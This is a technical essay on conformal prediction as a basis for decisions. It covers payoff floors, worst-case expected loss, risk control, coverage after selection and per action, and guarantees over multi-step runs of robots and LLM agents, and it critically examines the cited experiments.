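They tested a related planner that calibrates a separate region for each time step and revises its plan as the pedestrians move. In a simulation with three pedestrians, all positions stayed within the regions predicted at the start in 498 of 500 test runs. The target was 95%, so the regions were larger than necessary. In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and came too close to them in one of 100 runs, while the guarantee allows five.

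The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. To keep the planning problem solvable, the researchers let the planner relax the distance requirement, and they also used the smallest of several calibrated region sizes. The theorem does not cover the planner with these changes. The test also used prerecorded pedestrian trajectories, so it could not show what happens when people react.

The intersection also illustrates the common objection that large prediction sets lead to inaction. No plan fixed at the start worked for the whole crossing, because the regions for distant time steps were too large to drive around. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot" problem. Replanning helps because predictions for the next few seconds are more accurate. In the simulation with three pedestrians, it reduced the average cost of a trip from 414 to 367. However, the guarantee still requires the planner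 to find an acceptable plan at every step. A fallback action that is always acceptable would ensure this, but stopping may not qualify when another car is following.

### The highest guaranteed payoff

Many decisions are not simply acceptable or unacceptable. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study agents who want a payoff floor that holds with high probability. Such an agent chooses an action a(x) and a floor ν(x) for each case x so that

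P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where u is the payoff. Among all such choices, the agent wants the one with the highest average floor.

The payoffs below come from their experiment with chest X-rays, reduced to three conditions and three actions.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

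If the prediction set is {normal, pneumonia}, the worst payoffs are 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics and 4 for further tests. The max-min rule therefore selects further tests, which give a payoff of at least 4 for either label in the set. Other sets give the following results.

| Prediction set | Max-min action | Certified floor | Payoff if the set misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| {normal} | No action | 10 | 0 |
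| {pneumonia} | Antibiotics | 10 | 2 or 3 |
| {normal, pneumonia} | Further tests | 4 | 8 |
| {pneumonia, COVID-19} | Further tests | 7 | 4 |
| All three | Further tests | 4 | No miss possible |

A miss can be harmless. If the set is {normal, pneumonia} and the patient has COVID-19, the payoff of 8 is still above the floor. But if the set is {normal}, a miss means that a sick patient goes home and the payoff is 0. The floor of 10 does not reflect this risk.

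Kiyani and colleagues prove two results about the max-min rule. The first is for an agent who knows only the prediction sets and their coverage. If α is below one half, no rule has a better guarantee than max-min across all distributions consistent with that coverage. Whatever action a rule picks, the true outcome could always be the worst one in the set for that action. The proof allows a distribution in which every case is the one with the least favourable set, so other rules can do as well as max-min in this worst case.

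The second result is that an agent who wants a high floor can do as well with prediction sets as with full knowledge of the distribution. Take any rule a(x) with a valid floor ν(x), and let the set for x contain every outcome for which a(x) gives a payoff of at least ν(x). The true outcome lies in this set exactly when the payoff reaches the floor, so the set has the required coverage. The max-min rule applied to this set then guarantees a payoff of at least ν(x). Conversely, any set with the required coverage gives a valid floor, by the inclusion argument.

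The second result applies to sets designed for the decision. Suppose a patient has an 84% chance of having pneumonia, a 9% chance of being healthy and a 7% chance of having COVID-19. A method that adds the most likely conditions until it reaches 90% returns {pneumonia, healthy}, which has a floor of 4. The set {pneumonia, COVID-19} has a probability of 91% and a floor of 7. The hospital orders tests with either set, but it can guarantee a better result with the second.

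Their method, Risk-Averse Calibration, finds such sets from a model's probabilities and the payoffs. To set the coverage for each case, it computes the best floor attainable at every coverage level, then selects the level that maximises the floor plus a fixed reward per unit of coverage. The calibration data determine this reward, so average coverage is at least 1 − α even if the model is poor.

This method can leave difficult cases unprotected because only average coverage counts. Suppose 5% of patients are so ambiguous that full coverage would give them a floor of only 4. The method may use its permitted misses on these patients and give them a floor of 10, which raises the average floor by 0.3. The guarantee still holds on average, but the floors for the ambiguous patients are nearly meaningless.

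### Ranking the members of a set

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set does not rank its members. With the set {normal, pneumonia}, the max-min rule chooses tests whether the probability of pneumonia is 99% or 1%. At 99%, antibiotics have an expected payoff of 9.9 and tests about 7.0, so an agent who wants the highest average payoff does worse by relying on the set.

For an agent who wants a payoff floor, the objection applies only to sets built without regard to payoffs. Risk-Averse Calibration uses the probabilities to select which outcomes to include, so the agent does not need them afterwards. A user who receives ready-made sets can still partly recover how the outcomes rank in likelihood by counting how often each one occurred in past cases where the system reported the same set.

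The X-ray experiment compared the two approaches on images in four categories, the three above and lung opacity, with quarantine as a fourth action. Best responses to decision-calibrated forecasts had the highest average payoff, but they meant taking no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With α at 2%, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this share to below 10% and lowered the average payoff by less than 5%.

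The improvement is this large partly because the predictor is weak. With these payoffs, taking no action can be the best response only if the forecast probability of "normal" is above one half. The calibrated model must therefore have rated most COVID-19 patients as probably healthy, and a better model would leave less room for improvement.

In a second experiment, the system decided whether to recommend films. Its payoff was the user's rating minus 3 if it recommended a film and 0 if it didn't. At an α of 5%, Risk-Averse Calibration recommended 75% fewer of the films that users rated 1 or 2 than best responses did, but its average payoff was 15% lower.

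In both experiments, the researchers combined the max-min rule with three standard ways of building conformal sets. All three achieved the target coverage, but they had lower average floors and payoffs than Risk-Averse Calibration. Coverage alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method when the sets are meant to guide actions.

### When misses are expensive

The max-min rule ignores everything outside the set. If sending a sick patient home had a payoff of −1,000 instead of 0, the rule would still choose "no action" for the set {normal}. This makes it unsuitable for an agent who cares about expected loss, because even rare misses can account for most of the loss.

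Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, propose to minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions consistent with coverage. For an action a and a set S, this worst case is

L = ℓ_in + α · max(ℓ_out − ℓ_in, 0),

where ℓ_in is the largest loss of a inside the set and ℓ_out the largest loss outside it. The formula follows from asking how an adversary would distribute the probability. At least 1 − α must lie inside the set, and the adversary puts it on the worst outcome there. The remaining α goes to the worst outcome outside if that is even worse, and otherwise stays inside. With α = 0 the rule is the same as max-min.

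Their toy driving experiment uses images from a driving dataset. An object detector estimates whether something is close ahead, whether a vehicle is close on the left, and whether one is close on the right. The car can keep going, stop, or turn left or right. A collision has a loss of 60. Stopping has a loss of 6 if the road ahead is clear and 2 if it is blocked. Turning has a loss of 3, plus 2 if it was unnecessary.

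Suppose the prediction set contains two outcomes: nothing is nearby, or only the road ahead is blocked. Continuing could then lead to a loss of 60, stopping at most 6 and turning at most 5, so the max-min rule chooses turning. But if a vehicle is alongside, which the set leaves out, turning can lead to a loss of 65. With α = 5%, the worst expected loss is 5 + 0.05 × (65 − 5) = 8 for turning and 6 for stopping, so the new rule chooses stopping. It would choose turning only if α were below 1/60, or about 1.7%.

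Wang and Dobriban compared their full method, which also builds the sets to suit the new rule, with Risk-Averse Calibration and other baselines over 20 random splits of the data:

- **Certificate:** the average worst-case expected loss was as low as or lower than that of every baseline at all values of α.
- **Realised loss:** the actual average loss was also as low as or lower than that of every baseline. The loss of Risk-Averse Calibration began to rise at an α of about 3%, while that of the new method remained stable.
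- **Critical mistakes:** the new method chose actions that led to a collision less often than Risk-Averse Calibration did in the hazardous situations.

Changing only the decision rule also helped. With ordinary conformal sets, the new rule had lower certificates and lower realised losses than max-min once α reached 3%. The new rule minimises the certificate directly, so the realised losses and collisions are more informative. Still, the experiment classifies single images using invented loss values and does not test a car driving in traffic.

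The same researchers repeated the X-ray experiment with two sets of losses. With the original losses, the new method made fewer critical mistakes than Risk-Averse Calibration but had a slightly higher average loss. When they multiplied the losses from severe mistakes by ten, Risk-Averse Calibration got much worse as α grew, while the new method almost eliminated critical mistakes and had an average loss close to that of best responses.

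The formula explains the difference. For the set {normal}, further testing has a worst expected loss of 6 in both versions. Doing nothing has a worst expected loss of 10α with the original losses and 100α with the larger ones. With the original losses, doing nothing is better at any realistic α, so the two rules agree. With the larger losses, further testing is better once α exceeds 6%.

With conformal prediction, the certificate can be too low. The formula assumes that coverage is at least 1 − α for each individual case, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. Suppose a miss adds a loss of 60 in half of the cases and nothing in the other half. With α = 5%, the average penalty in the certificate is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. If all the misses fall in the half where a miss adds 60, the actual average penalty is 0.05 × 60 = 3.

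Accounting for misses with large losses also makes inaction more likely. If the loss from a collision is 6,000 instead of 60, the car stops under this rule even when the set contains only "nothing nearby", unless α is below 0.1%. At that level, conformal prediction needs at least 999 calibration cases for a finite threshold, and the sets may become so large that the car stops anyway. A better predictor or a safe action with a smaller loss would help, but a different decision rule would not.

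### Controlling an average loss directly

Under coverage, every miss counts the same, but a surgeon who relies on a model to outline a tumour cares how much of it the outline misses. An outline that misses one pixel is nearly as good as a perfect one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to losses that reflect the size of a miss, by keeping the expected value of a chosen loss below a target.

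The method needs a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it increases, for example by including more pixels in the outline. Let R(λ) be the average loss on n calibration cases, B the largest possible loss and α the target. The method picks the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term treats the new case as if it had the largest possible loss. With 99 calibration cases, B = 1 and a target of 10%, the average loss on the calibration data must be at most 9.09%. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this allows nine misses among the 99 cases, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

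The proof compares this choice with the setting that would be chosen if the new case's true losses were known. That setting keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α, so by exchangeability the new case's expected loss is also at most α. The actual method assumes the largest possible loss for the new case, so it picks a setting at least as cautious. If more caution never increases the loss, the same bound holds for the actual method.

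This last condition, monotonicity, requires that the loss never increase with λ in any case. The loss at the most cautious setting must also be at most α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever the target.

The experiments satisfied the condition, and their average losses were very close to the targets. Each row below summarises 1,000 random splits of the data.

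| Task | Loss | Calibration cases | Target | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining gut polyps | Share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Labelling objects in photographs | Share of true labels missed | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Classifying images in a hierarchy | Distance from the true class | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Answering questions | One minus the best word-overlap score | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

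The guarantee applies to the average loss, so a 10% loss on the polyp task could mean that the model misses a tenth of every polyp or all of one polyp in ten. A developer who considers the second case worse has to choose a loss that penalizes it more.

Monotonicity is a natural condition for outlines and label sets, but often isn't for decisions. In the X-ray example, let the loss be 10 minus the payoff. Enlarging the set from {normal} to {normal, pneumonia} changes the max-min action from no action to further tests. This lowers the loss for a patient with pneumonia from 10 to 3 but raises it for a healthy patient from 0 to 6.

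One remedy is to replace each loss with the largest loss at the same or any more cautious setting. The new loss is monotone and never smaller than the original, so the guarantee holds for the original loss too. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss, which gives a lower curve. But correcting the average involves comparing the curve with α without the allowance for the new case, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that method's guarantee only in the limit of large samples.

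*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. Monotonicity makes the choice of setting stable when one more case is added to the data, and this stability keeps the expected loss under control. Methods for other losses can therefore have a guarantee if their choice of setting is stable enough.

Correcting each loss separately is often too pessimistic for decisions in which caution can itself cause a loss. In the X-ray example, the most cautious set contains all three conditions and leads to further tests, which have a loss of 6 for a healthy patient. The correction therefore assigns every healthy patient a loss of at least 6 at every setting. If half of the patients are healthy, the method cannot certify an average loss below 3, even if the model diagnoses everyone correctly.

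## Why an average guarantee can fail for the cases and actions chosen

A system's prediction sets can have 90% coverage overall but lower coverage in the cases it acts on. Suppose it reports sets for 1,000 cases, and 900 of them contain the true outcome. In 400 cases the set contains a single outcome, and 80 of those sets are wrong. If the system acts only on these 400 cases, its coverage there is 80%. It leaves the other 600 cases to people, and coverage there is about 97%, since only 20 sets miss the true outcome.

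Misses tend to concentrate in small sets. When there are only two possible outcomes, a set containing both cannot miss, so every miss is a single-outcome set unless some sets are empty. All 100 misses would then fall among the 400 cases the system acts on, and a quarter of its actions would rest on a wrong prediction. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug discovery data in which the target error was 1%, but more than 30% of the {active} sets missed the true outcome.

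### How far coverage can fall

The error among selected cases has a simple upper bound:

P(miss | selected) = P(miss and selected) / P(selected) ≤ α / P(selected).

The inequality holds because cases that are both missed and selected are among the missed cases, which have probability at most α. With α = 10% and 40% of cases selected, the error among the selected cases is at most 25%, which the two-outcome example reaches. In the drug data, an error above 30% at a 1% target implies that at most about 3% of all compounds received the set {active}.

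A developer can use the bound to keep the error to at most 10% in any group that contains at least 40% of cases by setting the overall target to 4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this solution trivial because it enlarges the sets for all cases, regardless of difficulty. It also becomes impractical for small groups. If the system acts on 1% of cases, the same limit requires an overall target of 0.1%, and a finite threshold then requires at least 999 calibration cases.

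A user can also select among several sets for the same case. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who has several valid methods and always takes the smallest set. In the paper's worst case, one method, chosen at random each time, returns the empty set and the others return all outcomes. With ten methods, each one misses only 10% of the time, but the smallest set always misses because it is always empty.

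Dividing the target error by the number of methods would restore the guarantee but make the sets much larger. Hegazy and colleagues instead choose partly at random. If no method's probability of selection ever exceeds twice the probability assigned to it in advance, the error at most doubles. With ten methods assigned 10% each, the user can pick among the five smallest sets with probability 20% each, and a target error of 5% for each method keeps the error after selection to at most 10%.

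Changing the error target after looking at the sets causes a similar problem. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, describe an analyst who finds that most 95% sets contain both outcomes and switches to 80% sets. To make this switch valid, they use larger sets whose guarantee holds for all targets at once.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value favours options whose estimates are too high. Suppose ten options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated trials is the true value. But the highest of the ten estimates has an average of 1.54, so the estimate for the chosen option is too high by that amount on average. This effect is called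 the optimizer's curse. The average overestimate grows with the number of options, reaching about 2.5 with 100 options.

Calibrated forecasts can avoid the curse because, among options with forecast f, the true values average f. Unbiasedness means instead that, among options with true value v, the estimates average v. The agent sees the forecast but not the true value, so only calibration concerns what it can expect from its choice.

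With several options, the forecasts must be correct on average given all of them together. If V₁, …, V₁₀ are the true values and F₁, …, F₁₀ the forecasts, the condition is

E[Vᵢ | F₁, …, F₁₀] = Fᵢ for every option i.

The ten forecasts determine the winner, and under the condition, the winner's expected value given those forecasts equals its own forecast. This holds for every possible set of forecasts, so the winner is worth, on average, what the agent expected.

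In the example with ten worthless options, only a forecast of zero for every option meets this condition. More realistically, the true values also vary, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of an estimate's variance is then noise, so the correct forecast is half the estimate. The highest of ten estimates averages 2.18, and the true value of that option averages 1.09, as forecast. Halving requires knowing how much the true values vary. An analyst who wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 2 would multiply the estimates by 0.8 and expect the chosen option's true value to average 1.74.

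If all estimates are equally noisy, this correction changes what the agent expects but not which option it picks. If some are noisier than others, it can also change the choice. Suppose one option has an estimate of 3 with noise variance 4, and another has an estimate of 1.5 with noise variance 0.25. The corrected forecasts are 0.6 and 1.2, so the second option is better.

Even when the forecasts for each option are calibrated separately, they can overestimate the value of the option chosen. Suppose two roads are each worth 1 in good weather and 0 in bad weather, which occurs on half of all days. The forecast for the first road is always 0.5 and the forecast for the second is always exactly right, so each is calibrated on its own. A driver who takes the road with the higher forecast picks the second in good weather and the first in bad weather. The forecast for the chosen road averages 0.75,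 but its actual value averages 0.5, because the driver takes the first road only on days when it is worth 0. Decision calibration would detect this error because it compares forecasts with outcomes separately for the cases where each option is chosen.

### Why coverage for every individual case is not available

A guarantee that held for every individual case would solve many of these problems. Jin and Ren note that, for independent cases, it would imply coverage under any selection based only on the new cases' features. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can provide useful coverage at every value of a continuous feature without assumptions about the distribution.

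A method with a coverage guarantee at every feature value cannot give smaller sets just because outcomes vary smoothly with the features, since it cannot be established from a finite sample that the data are simple enough for smaller sets. Even on smooth data, a classifier with ten classes and a 90% guarantee of this kind would have to report at least nine classes on average.

Setting a separate threshold for each group still works if the groups are fixed in advance. The rule "forecast above 0.8" defines such a group, provided the model and the cutoff come from data not used for calibration. The 50 riskiest of today's patients are not such a group, because membership depends on the other patients. Neither are the cases with single-outcome sets, because the sets depend on the calibration data.

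### Comparing selected cases with each other

Selection-conditional coverage means coverage among the cases that a selection rule picks out:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | the case is selected) ≥ 1 − α.

Ordinary conformal prediction fails to provide it because it compares a selected case with all calibration cases, including many that the rule would have rejected. Jin and Ren's method, JOMI, finds the calibration cases that could have taken the selected case's place:

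1. Apply the selection rule to the new cases.
2. For a selected case and a candidate outcome y, exchange the case with one calibration case. The calibration case now counts as new, and the selected case joins the calibration data with outcome y.
3. Apply the rule again, and keep the calibration case if the rule selects it in its new position. Repeat this for every calibration case.
4. Compute the usual threshold from the scores of the kept cases, and include y in the set if its score is at or below the threshold.

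Suppose a clinic has 1,000 new patients and can follow up the 50 with the highest predicted risk. A calibration patient swapped in for one of these 50 would also be selected if their predicted risk exceeded the 51st patient's. The method therefore keeps only the calibration patients above this cutoff, which is about 100 out of 2,000 if they come from the same population as the new patients.

The proof repeats the rank argument within this smaller group. If the new case is pooled with all the calibration cases and we don't know which one is new, exchangeability makes each equally likely to be the new case. Learning that the rule selected the new case eliminates those it would have rejected in that position, but the rest remain equally likely. When y is the true outcome, the exchange test keeps exactly these remaining cases. The new case's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank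 among them, so the usual threshold gives the usual coverage. The proof requires that the order of the calibration data does not affect the selection.

Jin and Ren applied JOMI to drug discovery and health risk prediction. Ordinary sets covered too few of the selected cases under some selection rules and too many under others, while JOMI achieved the target coverage. Correcting for selection can therefore make sets smaller as well as larger. JOMI needs more data, however, because it uses only the kept cases. If fewer than nine remain and the target error rate is 10%, the set contains every outcome.

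The method also works when the rule selects cases by their preliminary prediction sets, for example those with a single outcome. But the new set for such a case may contain two outcomes, and a user who acts only when the new set still has a single outcome is selecting again. In the two-outcome example, JOMI allows about 40 misses among the 400 selected cases. If 200 of the new sets still have a single outcome, all the misses are among these 200, because a set with both outcomes cannot miss. The error rate among the cases the user acts on is then about 20%.

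Some methods instead control the false coverage rate, the expected share of misses among the selected cases. That share counts as zero when the rule selects nothing. With only one new case, the rate is the probability that the rule selects the case and its set misses. In the opening example it would be 8%, even though 20% of the actions are based on sets that miss. Any set with 90% coverage meets a 10% target for this rate, so controlling the rate offers no protection against selection when cases arrive one at a time.

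### Selecting from a stream

When cases arrive one at a time and the truth becomes known after each decision, a system can correct its threshold as it goes. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that changes the threshold only after selected cases, the ones the system acts on. With a target error α and a step size γ, a miss raises the threshold by γ(1 − α), and a correct set lowers it by γα. At a 10% target, nine correct sets undo the effect of one miss. If the threshold also changed after unselected cases, correct sets for those cases could offset misses on the selected ones.

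The guarantee requires no assumption about the data. If the scores lie between 0 and B and the step size stays constant, the share of misses among the first N selected cases is at most

α + (B + γ)/(Nγ).

For B = 1, γ = 0.05 and α = 10%, the bound is 31% after 100 selected cases and about 12% after 1,000. A system that rarely acts therefore takes a long time to reach a useful guarantee. The bound also applies to the share of errors over the whole sequence, so the error can be much higher during some periods.

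Humbert and colleagues prefer steps that shrink as selections accumulate. If the cases in a stream all follow one distribution and some regularity conditions hold, the error rate of each new decision then approaches the target. However, the bound for arbitrary data falls more slowly.

This method also avoids the second selection described above, because it can select a case based on the set it actually reports. But after enough misses, the threshold can rise so far that no set contains just one outcome. The system then stops selecting cases permanently, because it updates its threshold using only selected cases. Humbert and colleagues prove that this can happen to any method that combines a guarantee for arbitrary data with informative sets. They recommend restarting the method with all the data collected so far.

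### Coverage for each action

A system that chooses among several actions may need a guarantee for each of them. If surgery makes up 5% of a hospital's decisions, 95% overall coverage is compatible with a miss in every case that leads to surgery. Action-conditional coverage excludes this by requiring that

P(Y ∈ C(X) | a(X) = a) ≥ 1 − α for every action a,

where a(X) is the action that the max-min rule chooses from the set C(X). Since the payoff can fall below the certified floor only when the set misses, the floor then holds with probability at least 1 − α for each action.

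The sets determine the actions, and the actions determine the groups in which the sets need coverage. In the chest X-ray example, suppose too many patients with the set {normal} turn out to be ill. Adding pneumonia to some of these sets moves those patients from "no action" to "further tests". Both groups now contain different patients, so their coverage has to be checked again. JOMI doesn't solve this problem, because it treats the selection as settled before it builds the final sets.

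*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* proves that sets with action-conditional coverage lead to a policy whose floors hold for each action, with the same average floor. The converse holds for ordinary coverage but fails for action-conditional coverage. To turn a policy into sets, one would include in each case's set all outcomes for which the policy's action reaches its floor. But another action may have an even better worst case over that set. The max-min rule then chooses that action instead, which moves the case into the group of cases given that action, where coverage may be too low. The best policy based on prediction sets can therefore have a lower average floor than the best policy overall.

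The paper's algorithm, AC-RAC, replaces the single reward for coverage in Risk-Averse Calibration with a separate reward for each action:

1. For each case and coverage level, use the model's probabilities to find the action with the highest floor.
2. Choose the coverage level that maximises the floor plus the reward for that action's coverage.
3. Measure coverage among the cases assigned to each action. Raise the action's reward if coverage is too low, lower it if coverage is too high, and repeat with the new assignments.
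4. For a new case, carry out this fitting once for each candidate outcome, with the case and that outcome added to the calibration data. Report the outcomes that lie in the set obtained with their own fitted rewards.

The paper states that this achieves the target coverage for each action, but its proof doesn't show that the action used to group cases is the same as the action a user takes. The proof groups cases by the action that results when the rewards are fitted with the true outcome. A user doesn't know the true outcome and acts on the final set, which combines the results for all candidates.

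The researchers tested the algorithm on the X-ray task, with four diagnoses, four actions and a target error of 5%. They counted an action as a critical error if it led to a very bad payoff.

| | AC-RAC | Risk-Averse Calibration | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 4.9% | 30.9% | 44.5% |
| Antibiotics | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Quarantine | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Further tests | 91.3% | 68.4% | 53.7% |
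| Critical errors | 0.35% | 3.99% | not listed |
| Average number of diagnoses in the set | 3.37 | 3.25 | no sets |

The researchers report that only AC-RAC came close to the target error for every action, while the other set-based methods missed too often for some actions and too rarely for others. AC-RAC's average payoff floor was slightly lower than that of Risk-Averse Calibration. In the film recommendation task, AC-RAC met the target for both actions, made fewer critical errors and had an average payoff within 5% of Risk-Averse Calibration's.

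A further test supports a more cautious reading. The researchers made one action progressively rarer in the calibration data, from 5.3% of cases to 0.1%. Coverage for that action stayed at about 93%, a clear improvement on the 87% for Risk-Averse Calibration but still below the 95% target. Overall coverage, at 94.5% to 94.6%, was also slightly too low, because a method with 95% coverage for every action must have at least 95% overall.

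### What the stronger guarantee costs

A small change in a set can change the action. The X-ray sets grew by only 3.7%, from which the researchers conclude that AC-RAC is not excessively cautious, but the share of patients sent for tests rose from 68% to 91%, and the share left without any action fell from 31% to 5%. Much of the reduction in critical errors probably comes from this shift. Testing everyone would never give a payoff below 4 and would require no model, so the experiment cannot show how well the method works with a predictor good enough to justify more decisive actions.

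Each action also needs its own data. The X-ray experiment had about 2,100 calibration images, of which roughly 58 would lead to quarantine and 23 to antibiotics. An ordinary threshold for a fixed group needs at least 19 cases at a 5% error target, so even this dataset barely has enough cases for antibiotics. The paper also gives an upper limit on coverage, meant to show that the sets are not needlessly large, but for quarantine this limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

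The theory covers only finite lists of actions. The method kept critical errors at 0.21% with six, eight and ten actions, but the researchers invented the additional actions and their payoffs. For a continuous choice, such as a drug dose, a developer could allow only certain values and apply the guarantee to those. Allowing more closely spaced values would permit better doses but leave fewer calibration cases for each.

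The guarantee is unnecessary for some actions. Not recommending a film has a payoff of 0 whether or not the user would have liked it, so it does no harm if the prediction set misses the user's true rating. Requiring 95% coverage for that action may enlarge the sets without protecting anyone. When only one action is dangerous, such as surgery or releasing a patient without review, a guarantee for that action alone would be enough and would require less data.

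## From guarantees on single steps to guarantees on whole runs

A guarantee for each action still covers one decision at a time. A software agent that books a trip takes many steps per request, and the traveller cares whether the whole run succeeds. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each correct 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the run. The chance that a run succeeds then depends on how the errors are spread across runs. It is 60% if errors are independent (0.95 to the tenth power), 95% if all errors fall in the same runs, and 50% if no two errors share a run.

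### Why step guarantees do not multiply

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) gives an example with two steps and one fair coin. In the first version, both steps succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. In the second, the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so an agent that reports 50% confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives a 25% chance that the whole run succeeds, but the actual chance is 50% in the first version and zero in the second.

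If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their successes, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the coin this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which equals 1/2 when ρ = 1 and 0 when ρ = −1. Multiplying the step probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. The products are then 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 0 in the two versions. Ordinary step calibration does not provide these conditional probabilities.

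One reply is that the example depends on what counts as a successful step. Lin and colleagues consider a label under which a step succeeds only if the run can still succeed afterwards. In the second version the run can never succeed, so the first step always fails and 50% is no longer a calibrated confidence. But this doesn't help with the first version, where each step still succeeds on heads and the product is still 25%. The agent also can't observe this label during a run, since whether the run can still succeed is what it is trying to predict.

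Lin and colleagues had the language model Qwen3.5-9B attempt 512 episodes of up to 50 steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They counted a step as correct if it did not increase the number of actions that a built-in planner still needed to reach the goal. Over the first 20 steps, the product of the step success rates was 49%, but 62% of runs contained no wrong step. Over all 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Errors clustered in the same runs, so multiplying the true success rates underestimated the share of runs without errors.

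In a separate test with chains of four questions, multiplying the agent's reported confidences erred in the other direction, giving an estimate that was far too high. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence at single steps shifted the estimate by 47 percentage points, while dependence between steps shifted it by only 5. For this agent, more accurate step confidences would have improved the estimate much more than a better formula for combining them.

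### Bounds that use only the steps

The union bound needs no assumption about dependence. If step k fails with probability at most αₖ, then

P(at least one step fails) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K.

The sum of the steps' error rates counts a run with several failures more than once, so it can overstate the share of runs that fail but not understate it. To guarantee that at least 90% of ten-step runs succeed, a developer can allow each step an error rate of 1%. Conformal prediction then needs at least 99 calibration cases per step, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest score among them. The resulting prediction sets may be so large that the agent can rarely act on them.

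Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, also proves a stronger bound under an extra condition. Among the runs in which all earlier steps succeeded, step k must fail with probability at most αₖ. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives

P(all steps succeed) ≥ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ⋯ (1 − α_K).

For ten steps with a 5% error each, this guarantees a success rate of 60% instead of 50%. Ordinary coverage does not satisfy the condition. If each of the ten steps fails in a separate 5% of runs, only 55% of runs are still intact after nine steps. The tenth step then fails in 5/55, or 9%, of these, and only 50% of all runs succeed.

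A developer can satisfy the condition by fixing the thresholds for the earlier steps and calibrating step k on fresh runs that passed all of them. But this leaves fewer runs for each later step, and the benefit is small when the target is strict. For a 90% success rate over ten steps, the product bound allows an error of 1.05% per step, compared with 1% under the union bound.

### Calibrating on the largest score

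The union bound has to allow for the worst possible dependence between steps. A developer who has complete runs can use the dependence that actually occurs:

1. For each calibration run, compute the score of the true outcome at every step and keep only the largest.
2. Set the threshold from these largest scores in the usual way.
3. In a new run, use this threshold at every step.

All the sets in a run contain the truth exactly when the run's largest score is at or below the threshold. The rank argument therefore applies to whole runs, however the steps within a run depend on each other. The tube planner for pedestrians used the same construction, with prediction errors as scores.

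If a planner makes new predictions at every step, the guarantee has to cover every prediction it acts on. Suppose a car replans every half second and drives only the first half second of each plan. Its safety depends on a series of half-second predictions, so the developer should calibrate on the largest half-second error in each recorded walk. Predictions further ahead affect the route, but the car replaces them before relying on them. If the car commits to two seconds of driving at a time, the calibration must include all errors up to two seconds ahead. Coverage has to hold over the whole run, because 95% coverage at each of 20 moments still allows a miss in every run.

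*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies largest-score calibration to a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to entries in a knowledge base and assigns each a type. Calibrating the three stages separately at 90% gave end-to-end coverage of 86.5%. Coverage was 93.4% with the union bound and 96.4% with largest-score calibration.

The theorem is correct, but this experiment barely tests it, and its figures are weak evidence of how errors combine. The first stage alone reached 86.0% coverage against a target of 90%. That coverage rose to 90.2% when Kotte randomly mixed the calibration and test sentences, so most of the shortfall came from a difference between the two datasets. The largest-score method reached 76.6% against a target of 80%. The scores also use the models' predicted labels instead of the true labels, so the coverage figures measure how often the pipeline was confident enough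 to pass, which may differ from how often its sets contained the truth.

A single threshold can also be inefficient when one stage usually has much higher scores than the others. That stage largely determines the threshold, so the other stages get unnecessarily large sets. Rescaling each stage's scores using separate data reduces this problem.

### Robots that ask for help

Three years earlier, *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the largest-score approach to language-model planners. It introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. At each step a language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "not listed here". The model assigns each option a probability, and conformal prediction keeps the options whose probability is above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out.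 Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

For tasks with several steps, the researchers labelled the correct option at every step of each calibration scenario. They scored each scenario by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step. The robot can apply the resulting threshold one step at a time, without knowing what it will see later.

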